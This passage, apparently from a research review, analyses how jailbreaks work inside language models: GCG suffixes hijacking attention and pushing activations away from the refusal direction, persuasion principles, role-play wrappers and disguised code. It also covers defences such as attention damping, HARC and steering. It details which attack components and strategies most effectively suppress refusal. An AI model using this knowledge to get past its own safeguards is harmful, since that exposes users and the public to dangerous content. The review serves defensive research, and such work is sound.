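Arditi and colleagues, who identified the refusal direction, also examined how one optimized suffix affected the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations at the last token before the reply. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

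The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high when random text followed them, but the optimized suffix lowered it to roughly the level of harmless instructions. Adding random text after a request is therefore not enough to suppress the refusal signal.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the source of the drop. Each attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the part of that vector along the refusal direction is the head's contribution to the signal. The eight heads with the largest contributions normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the optimized suffix was added, their attention moved to it and their contribution fell sharply. Arditi and colleagues describe this as the suffix "hijacking" the heads' attention.

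Arditi and colleagues observed the heads without changing them, so their experiment does not show that the shift in attention caused the harmful answers. The heads may have stopped signalling refusal because they no longer registered the harmful request, but the experiment does not establish this. Arditi and colleagues also say that studying a single suffix on a single model cannot give a full account.

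Their result seems to conflict with *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), which reports that suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right, since a suffix might suppress the refusal direction without changing the separate harmfulness direction.

### Cutting and restoring the path

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested cause and effect on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B for 300 requests, optimizing each 20-token suffix for a single request. They then added suffixes from intermediate steps of the same searches, for a total of 1,200 that are not all independent. They paired these suffixes with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A trained classifier graded the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted grades of at least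 0.65 as successes and grades up to 0.35 as failures.

In a transformer, information can pass from one token to a later one only through attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when they blocked attention to the chat-template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply, but only occasionally did one fail when they blocked attention to the opening of the reply. Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through the chat-template tokens.

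Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix only produces the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for. They supplied the opening themselves and again blocked the path to the chat-template tokens. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. If the suffix only produced the opening, and the model then complied because of its tendency to continue text, blocking the path should have made little difference once the opening was in place. The result therefore counts against the simplest account of GCG as a case of competing objectives.

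The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had failed to get a harmful answer and the other had succeeded. The model was given the failed prompt, with the attention outputs at its chat-template tokens replaced by those from the successful prompt. In most cases, the model then gave a harmful answer. Also replacing the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply made the effect slightly stronger.

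Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that the path from the suffix to the chat-template tokens is necessary for the jailbreak and mostly sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is strong, but the evidence that it is sufficient is less specific. The attention outputs combine information from every earlier token, including the request, so replacing them transfers the effect of the whole successful prompt, not just the suffix. The same experiment might well work for role-play, because a role-play prompt would also have to affect the last chat-template token to change the first word of the reply.

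### Measuring a suffix's share

To find out what was unusual about GCG, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last chat-template token. In a given layer, the attention output $Y$ at that token is the sum of a contribution $Y_i$ from each token $i$, added up over all the heads. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

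The numerator is the dot product of the group's contribution with the total, so a group scores highly if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The scores of all the groups add up to 1.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3), the request (0, 1) and the template (1, −1). The total is (4, 3), and its squared length is 25. The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 3 × 3)/25 = 0.84, the request's is 3/25 = 0.12 and the template's is 1/25 = 0.04. In this example, the suffix almost entirely determines what attention adds to the token. A score is negative if a group's contribution points against the total.

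Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests: random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, and a handcrafted jailbreak with a forceful demand for an agreeable opening. All were about 20 tokens long, so length cannot explain the differences. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind, including the handcrafted jailbreak. The request's contribution shrank. In one example, it began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

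GCG suffixes also had unusually high dominance when they followed harmless requests, so the pattern is not just a side effect of the model giving a harmful answer.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put every item in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a Qwen model, the correlation was 0.62 at the best layer, across 100 suffixes. On Gemma, the relationship held even among prompts the model refused, which makes it less likely that success itself produced the high dominance.

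Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the failed GCG prompts varied widely in dominance. The score also measures only the size of a suffix's contribution. A suffix could dominate because it contains a strong instruction or because the model responds erratically to strange text. High dominance is therefore compatible with both the off-manifold account and the safety-training account.

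### Damping the largest contributions

If dominance makes the attack work, reducing it should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed a defence that does this without having to identify the suffix. It ranks all contributions from the user's message to the chat-template tokens by attention score and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on 1,500 GCG prompts for each of three models. They chose the prompts so that 60% were successes, 20% failures and 20% borderline. Each model therefore started with a 60% attack success rate, which doesn't measure how vulnerable it was.

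| Model | Success before damping | Success after damping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% |

The models' general abilities changed little. Their MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point, and their win rates against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell by at most 2.2 points. The defence therefore didn't work by making the models unable to answer.

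This is the best evidence that a few strong connections matter for GCG. But the prompts came from searches against the undefended models, and a new search against the damped model might find suffixes that work through weaker connections. The test also included only GCG prompts, so it doesn't show whether the defence affects role-play. It might weaken role-play too, because it can damp contributions from any part of a user's message.

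### Shifts along and across the refusal direction

The dominance score doesn't show which way a suffix moves the model's activations. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* to learn why a suffix optimized for one request often works on another. They used 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests.

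They split the effect of a suffix into two parts. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone, $a'$ is the activation with the suffix and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the two parts are, up to the scaling of the first,

$$\text{push} = \langle a, \hat{r} \rangle - \langle a', \hat{r} \rangle, \qquad \text{sideways shift} = \lVert (a' - a) - \langle a' - a, \hat{r} \rangle \hat{r} \rVert.$$

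The push is how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction, and the sideways shift is how far it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the push is 4 and the sideways shift is 3.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 990,000 pairs of requests and suffixes for each language model, leaving out pairs in which the suffix had been optimized for that request. The table shows the predicted change in the log odds of success for a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor, with the others at their averages.

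| Model | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift | Request's original alignment with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) |

A value of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, and 3.61 multiplies them by about 37. The push had a stronger effect than the sideways shift on every model, and a larger sideways shift made success less likely on Vicuna and Llama 2. On its own, the sideways shift had predicted success on all four models, probably in part because it was associated with the push.

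These results are some evidence against a crude version of the off-manifold account, in which any large change in the model's activations disrupts refusal, because movement in one particular direction matters much more. But the evidence is limited, because the sideways shift does not measure distance from natural text. Ordinary requests on different topics also differ in directions unrelated to refusal.

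All three hypotheses predict that the push is important, so this result is also not very surprising, but it does show that Arditi and colleagues' single suffix was not a fluke. In the statistical model, the measured factors account for about 69% of the variation on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred better between requests with similar meanings, but similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model. A suffix optimized for a request about fraud may work almost as well on an unrelated one, which suggests that many suffixes act on something general, such as the tendency to refuse, rather than on the topic.

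### Whether the shifts have recognisable content

If suffixes work through patterns the model learned from ordinary text, it may be possible to identify those patterns inside the model. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *From Stories to Features*, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. To find each direction, they had language models write matched stories about the two concepts, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories.

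They then compared activations just before the reply with and without a suffix from a faster version of GCG. The largest shifts were towards concepts such as producing harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a proxy for the real goal. On Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. This is relevant to mismatched generalization because it suggests the model may process a garbled suffix somewhat like an encoded request.

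However, the labels should be read with caution. Scherbakov and colleagues chose the concepts for their relevance to AI safety, so the largest shifts were bound to have safety-related labels. They also warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. A shift towards "producing harmful content" might just reflect that the model is about to comply.

In a more informative experiment, they steered the models against the shifted directions and scored the replies for harmful content from 0 to 1. On Qwen3 8B, the average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 when steering along random directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The models rarely refused harmless requests under the same steering. The directions evidently matter for the attack, at least on these models, but this does not establish that the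 directions' labels describe what the suffix means.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares optimized suffixes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Suffixes optimized on different models activated overlapping features. The average Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two suffixes share by the number that either activates, was 0.36, compared with 0.09 against random baselines. If the feature sets were of equal size, two suffixes would share about half their features, and a suffix and a random string would share about a sixth.

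The overlap makes it less likely that each search finds an unrelated quirk of one model. It may also help explain why suffixes sometimes transfer between models. But GCG suffixes often contain similar punctuation and pieces of code, which could activate the same features without causing the jailbreak. Comparing successful suffixes with unsuccessful ones from the same searches would help show whether the shared features contribute to the jailbreak.

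### Drowning out the request and persuading the model

Evidence from Gemma suggests that a GCG suffix works largely by overwhelming the request's contribution just before the reply. The model still answers the request, so the suffix seems to reduce the request's influence on the decision to refuse while leaving enough information about it for later tokens to use. GCG may therefore differ less from persuasion than this first suggests, since persuasion also requires the model to use the request, along with the argument around it, to give a relevant answer.

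Dominance was lower for the handcrafted jailbreak than for the optimized suffixes, a difference of degree. That jailbreak was a short, forceful instruction placed after the request, and it gave the model no character to play and no reason to comply. It is closer to prefix injection than to persuasion, so its lower dominance is weak evidence of how a long role-play scenario would score.

Readable suffixes can also suppress refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes that presented harmful requests as fiction or satire. These reduced the activity of refusal-related features by 72% on Gemma 2 2B and 35% on Llama 3.1 8B. In one example on Gemma, a single framing word accounted for a large part of the drop. Successful jailbreaks that paraphrased the whole request produced similar reductions, of 73% and 40%.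 Yeo and colleagues had no gibberish results to compare because they could not get GCG to work on these models, although Ben-Tov and colleagues did. One would expect any successful attack to reduce the activity of refusal features.

Readable jailbreaks can also reduce a model's attention to the harmful request. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) compared the attention a model gave to a request inside a jailbreak with the attention it gave to the same request alone. During GCG searches on Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. In finished prompts, they replaced varying shares of the text around the request with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. They found this for GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples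 of the behaviour the attacker wants.

The placeholder kept the prompts at a similar length, which rules out the simplest explanation that extra tokens dilute attention. But almost any meaningful text may attract more attention than a row of placeholders, so a better control would use harmless stories or conversations of the same length. Attention scores also leave out the size and direction of the information each token supplies, which the dominance score includes.

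Hu, Chen and Ho built a defence that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens of the prompt. They tested it on a pool of successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, and the success rate fell from 100% to an average of 51% across four models. Because this figure combines the attacks, it does not show whether the defence worked equally well on gibberish and fluent text.

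*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides one sign of a difference between the attacks. It describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have five refusal directions instead of relying on one. GCG reduced activity along all five by 10–15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR reduced it by 53–58% along the first two and by 25–45% along the others. The attacks may suppress refusal in different ways, but the GCG suffixes could also have been weaker against this model. The model's unusual training also makes it an uncertain guide to ordinary models.

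None of these experiments shows a double dissociation. Ben-Tov and colleagues found an intervention that stops many GCG attacks, but they did not test it on role-play or persuasion. None of the other studies found an intervention that stops role-play or persuasion attacks but leaves GCG working.

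## What role-play and persuasion do inside a model

Almost any word in a fluent jailbreak might contribute to the result, so researchers need pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, such as who is asking or whether the prompt sets up a role-play.

### Persuasion with matched controls

In 2024, Yi Zeng and others classified forty persuasion techniques. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that paraphrasing harmful requests with these techniques made attacks more successful. Stronger models were sometimes more susceptible than weaker ones, according to a summary in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). But a persuasive paraphrase also differs from a plain request in length, tone and vocabulary, so its success does not show that the persuasion was responsible.

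*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasive prompts with controls that kept most of the wording but removed the persuasion. Across 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. In the test of authority, the user claimed that someone had promised the model would help. That person was a famous AI developer in the persuasive version and someone who knew nothing about AI in the control. Compliance with the insult request was 72% with the developer's name and 32% in the control. Across seven principles of persuasion, average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

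In a later, larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). They used requests about six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

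| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others often do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
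| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A larger favour from the user | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The two authority prompts differ only in who asks the question, so the content of the prompt must explain the increase. The commitment comparison is less well controlled, because the persuasive version adds an exchange in which the model answers a similar question, and the model might simply continue that pattern.

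The choice of baseline also matters. In the published example, the control for commitment is the plain request alone, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. Under authority, unity, liking and reciprocity, compliance was below 47% even with persuasion. The scenarios around these requests apparently made the models more cautious, and the persuasion only partly offset this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models respond to social cues, but weaker evidence that these cues make effective jailbreaks.

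Jordan found a similar problem when testing the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The test used nine commercial models and 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about real institutions. A harmless warm-up question lowered compliance on all nine models. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a larger one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. All nine models complied less often after refusing an unrelated request than after refusing a related one, so the content of the first request mattered.

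These questions asked for opinions rather than dangerous information, and no model became significantly more compliant when Jordan tried the technique on refusals from public benchmarks. But the opposite results for Claude and Gemini make it unlikely that all persuasion exploits one weakness that every chat model shares.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. This explanation fits competing objectives, since the pull to comply would come from parts of training other than safety training. The models' reasoning sometimes included the observation that the user was flattering them. But persuasion might instead make a request seem less harmful, for example by suggesting that it comes from a chemistry student. Compliance rates can't distinguish a model that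 fails to detect the harm from one that detects it and answers anyway.

### Where the refusal signal weakens under role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li looked for this difference inside Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard collection, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic and in the same form. They placed both requests in four role-play wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study.

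Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average across the four wrappers. For the Llama and Qwen models, the prompts without role-play also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, and this difference may have contributed to the drop. Gemma's refusals also fell sharply, though it had no system message in either condition.

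To see what had changed, Chowdhury, Chang and Li subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. If $r$ is this contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ is the contrast inside a wrapper, their score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. If $r$ is (4, 0) and $\delta$ is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If $\delta$ is (0.4, 1), the score is 1.6/16, or 0.1.

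They calculated the score at the request's tokens, calling it harmfulness retention, and at the chat-template tokens just before the answer, calling it refusal transfer. The table shows the AdvBench averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | Before the answer, refusal lost | Before the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
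| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

The contrast remains fairly strong at the request but is weak by the time the answer begins, a pattern that Chowdhury, Chang and Li call safety-relay attenuation. The contrast also changed direction. In Llama on AdvBench, it kept 99% of its length at the request but only 29% just before the answer, where its cosine similarity to the original contrast was 0.47. The pattern was similar on HarmBench.

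The score at the request was about as high when the model still refused (0.74 to 0.83) as when role-play succeeded, so it does not separate the two outcomes. The score before the answer was lower when role-play succeeded, but it fell to about 0.3 even when the model refused. Role-play therefore weakens the signal in both cases and succeeds when it weakens it further. Some wrappers left few refusals to compare, but the gap in the second score remained after the researchers excluded the smallest groups.

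The high score at the request is less impressive given the method. Each token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations there. The paired requests also contain different words, so some of the contrast at those tokens may reflect wording rather than a representation of harm. The result is still evidence against the simple idea that role-play erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests from the start.

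### Persona, scenario and instructions

Chowdhury, Chang and Li also divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario around the request and a set of instructions for the answer, and tested all eight combinations of these parts. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over 457 of the harmful requests and all four wrappers. The remaining replies were neither harmful answers nor refusals.

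| Added to the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each component has a modest effect alone, but the full wrapper produces harmful answers 80.2% of the time. If the separate effects added up, the rate would be about 35%, or about 41% if they added up in log odds. When the averages include Qwen3, adding a scenario to the instructions raises the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding instructions to a scenario raises it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raises it by a further 12.4.

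The two large effects, of 38.4 and 53.7 points, are better supported than the claim that the components reinforce one another. The judges marked about 16% of all labels as uncertain, mostly on replies they had counted as harmful answers. If all the uncertain and intermediate labels were resolved in the least favourable way, the two large effects would shrink but remain positive, while the effect of the persona and the extra effect of combining a scenario with instructions could disappear or reverse.

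A model can also stop refusing without giving the help the attacker wanted. Models refuse prompts that combine a persona with a scenario at almost the same rate as prompts that combine a scenario with instructions, but the rate of harmful answers is about 15 points lower for the first kind.

### Restoring refusal

If the weakened contrast causes the harmful answers, restoring it should restore refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li added the missing part, $r - \delta$, to the activations just before the answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, refusal returned in 100% of cases for several combinations of model and wrapper. Removing the original contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. They computed and tested these edits on the same requests, so the best figures are probably somewhat too high. The effect also varied widely. On Qwen3, adding the missing part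 raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise and by 0.2 for the military briefing.

In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the settings in advance and used 258 other pairs of requests, though many of these had appeared in earlier stages of the project. They left each prompt unchanged but shifted the model's activations towards their average for prompts without a given component. Without a persona, undoing the effect of the scenario cut harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models, and undoing the effect of the instructions cut them by 10.9 to 35.0 points. The results were less consistent with a persona.

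Editing the activations to undo the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The edited activations clearly influence whether the model refuses, but the edit seems to increase refusal in general rather than restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

In Llama, the scenario and the instructions appear to depend on different parts of the network. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. For the instructions, replacing the output of the step after attention in layer 10 caused the largest reduction, 33.3 points. Replacing random groups of heads did not have comparable effects.

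The role of these parts is less clear. The researchers suspected that the heads in layer 15 respond to whether the prompt asks the model to act out an activity or to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs from "act out" prompts into "analyse" prompts reduced harmful answers, but copying between differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed them. All of this work on individual components used one wrapper on one model. Attention hijacking by GCG affects the same tokens just before the answer, but the work did not include optimized suffixes, so the two attacks may affect those tokens through different mechanisms.

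### Persona prompts, rewritten requests and disguised code

Role-play wrappers leave the request visible, but other fluent attacks rewrite or disguise it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DAN supplies a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. For successful prompts, the researchers measured activity along a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's message and along the refusal direction at the chat-template tokens. The table shows the results for layer 27 of Llama and what happened once the model began to answer.

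| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN prompts produce a harmfulness signal but little refusal signal, which resembles safety-relay attenuation. CodeAttack prompts are much like harmless prompts on both signals. PAIR prompts show the opposite pattern to DAN, with a harmfulness signal even lower than that of harmless prompts.

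Chua and colleagues found that under PAIR, the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway. This result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a jailbreak works because refusal fails to activate. It also does not fit their own conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

Perhaps a model refuses only when it also detects harm. That would explain the PAIR result, but it is hard to reconcile with what Arditi and colleagues found, which is that adding the refusal direction makes models decline harmless requests. The signal may also have been too weak or appeared too late in the network to matter. Layer 27 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, and activity along a direction there may not have the same effect as adding the direction at an earlier layer.

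The harmfulness measure could also be flawed. Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The direction may partly track the blunt style of the AdvBench requests, so a PAIR rewrite could score low because it is phrased differently. The matched pairs in the role-play experiments reduce this problem. The pattern was also less clear on Qwen, where DAN and PAIR showed moderate to high activity on both measures, although CodeAttack still resembled harmless prompts.

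Chua and colleagues also computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again, but the model still gave the harmful answer. They interpret this as recognition that comes too late to change the reply. However, they plotted each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

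### Training the two signals to occur together

Chua and colleagues used these results to design a training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, or HARC. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the two directions. For harmful requests, one part of the training loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

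The loss is zero only if both similarities are at least 0.5. A request with a harmfulness similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, because its refusal similarity is 0.4 below the threshold. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The method applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals and penalises changes in its answers to harmless requests.

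They tested the result on PAIR, persuasive paraphrases, DeepInception (a science-fiction scenario) and CodeAttack, with 100 requests for each. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies, rescaled from a five-point grade to a range from 0 (safest) to 1 (most harmful). "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same set of requests, without the coupling loss.

| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack |
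|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Llama, refusal training | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Llama, HARC | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, original | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, refusal training | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, HARC | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

HARC greatly weakened the first three attacks, but so did refusal training, especially on Llama, so the coupling loss is not the main reason for those gains. HARC had a clearer advantage in reducing mistaken refusals. Llama originally refused 10.9% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% after HARC and 23.9% after refusal training. However, an attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC's protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

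HARC barely weakened CodeAttack on either model. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens a signal the model already has, and that disguised code produces almost none of that signal.

The experiment included no gibberish attack. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed that type of attack. The fluent attacks also differed between the map and the training test. DAN appears only in the map, and persuasion and DeepInception appear only in the test.

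### Whether semantic jailbreaks are one phenomenon

CodeAttack fits mismatched generalization well. The models can read the code well enough to produce the harmful content, but they process the prompt much as they would a harmless one. Refusal training weakened the other three attacks but not CodeAttack, which also supports this explanation. Strengthening a model's tendency to refuse should help when that tendency is competing with another, but not when the model fails to recognise that there is anything to refuse.

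Role-play fits the competing-objectives explanation better, because the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but goes along with the scenario. However, a gap in safety training could produce the same pattern. If a model learned to connect harm with refusal mainly from plain requests, it might still recognize harm inside an elaborate scenario but fail to refuse. The internal measurements show where the signal weakens, but not whether a competing objective overrode it or training never extended it to that kind of prompt.

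PAIR resembles CodeAttack on the harmfulness measure and DeepInception in how it responds to refusal training. Persuasion responded to refusal training in much the same way, but neither study measured the model's internal signals under persuasion.

When Chua and colleagues trained the HARC version of Qwen further with direct preference optimization, the score for CodeAttack fell from 0.34 to 0.19, while PAIR rose from 0.14 to 0.35, persuasion from 0.04 to 0.27 and DeepInception from 0.01 to 0.23. A change in the model's overall strength of refusal would not easily explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The evidence is tentative, because it comes from one training run and the same step lowered all four scores on Llama. But if fluent attacks can differ this much from one another, a difference between GCG and any one of them may have little to do with gibberish. A fair comparison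 needs several kinds of fluent attack, including at least one that states the request openly and one that disguises it.

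## Direct comparisons within the same models

A fair comparison of GCG with fluent attacks must test both on the same models and with the same measurements. Two studies that did this reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026 version) argues that very different jailbreaks share an internal mechanism, while *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) argues that different jailbreaks work through distinct mechanisms.

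### Stopping other attacks with a vector from GCG

Ball and colleagues collected 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, mostly from the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues. The most effective kinds included personas, demands that the reply open agreeably, requests buried among harmless writing tasks, and GCG with a separate suffix for each request. For each kind, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average shift it caused across 282 requests in the model's activations at the end of the instruction.

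They then subtracted this vector from a middle layer, at every token, while the model processed jailbreaks that had already worked, so the success rate before the change was 100%. For each kind of attack, they tested 20 prompts that had not been used to compute that attack's vector. On Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, subtracting the GCG vector cut the average success rate across all the attacks to 0%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 66%.

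Vectors from the other attacks also stopped most GCG prompts. On these three models, each left at most three of the 20 GCG prompts working, while the random vector left 12 to 14.

Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. With the GCG vector added, the models gave harmful answers to between 79% and 93% of 70 harmful requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Ball and colleagues computed the GCG vector by averaging across requests that each had a different suffix, which should have removed most of what was peculiar to any one string. The vector still defeated refusal, so it is less likely that each suffix depends on an unrelated quirk of the model.

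These experiments are good evidence that gibberish and fluent attacks share a weakness in one of the four senses set out earlier, in that the same remedy works against both. However, subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna models and by 16 points on Qwen, where it stopped nearly every attack. Some of the protection on Qwen may therefore come from general disruption of the model.

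The GCG result also does not cover models with stronger safety training. Ball and colleagues added three Llama models in the 2026 version but built no GCG vector for them, because earlier work had found GCG too weak on such models. They mainly used an attack that combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and a suffix found by random search. Vectors from this attack transferred well to other attacks, but because it mixes fluent text and gibberish, the result cannot separate the effects of the two.

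### Whether the vectors simply restore refusal

Two attacks can have similar vectors, and each vector can stop the other attack, even if the attacks share nothing except their effect on refusal. Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates. The first tracks refusal, the second changes only under GCG, and the third changes only under role-play. A plain harmful request is at (5, 0, 0). GCG shifts it by (−4, 3, 0) and role-play by (−4, 0, 3), so the role-play prompt is at (1, 0, 3). Subtracting the GCG vector from the role-play prompt gives

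$$(1, 0, 3) - (-4, 3, 0) = (5, -3, 3).$$

Refusal is back at full strength. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 16/25, or 0.64, which is within the range of average similarities that Ball and colleagues measured across models (0.49 to 0.66). A random vector is a poor control for this possibility because it contains almost none of the refusal component.

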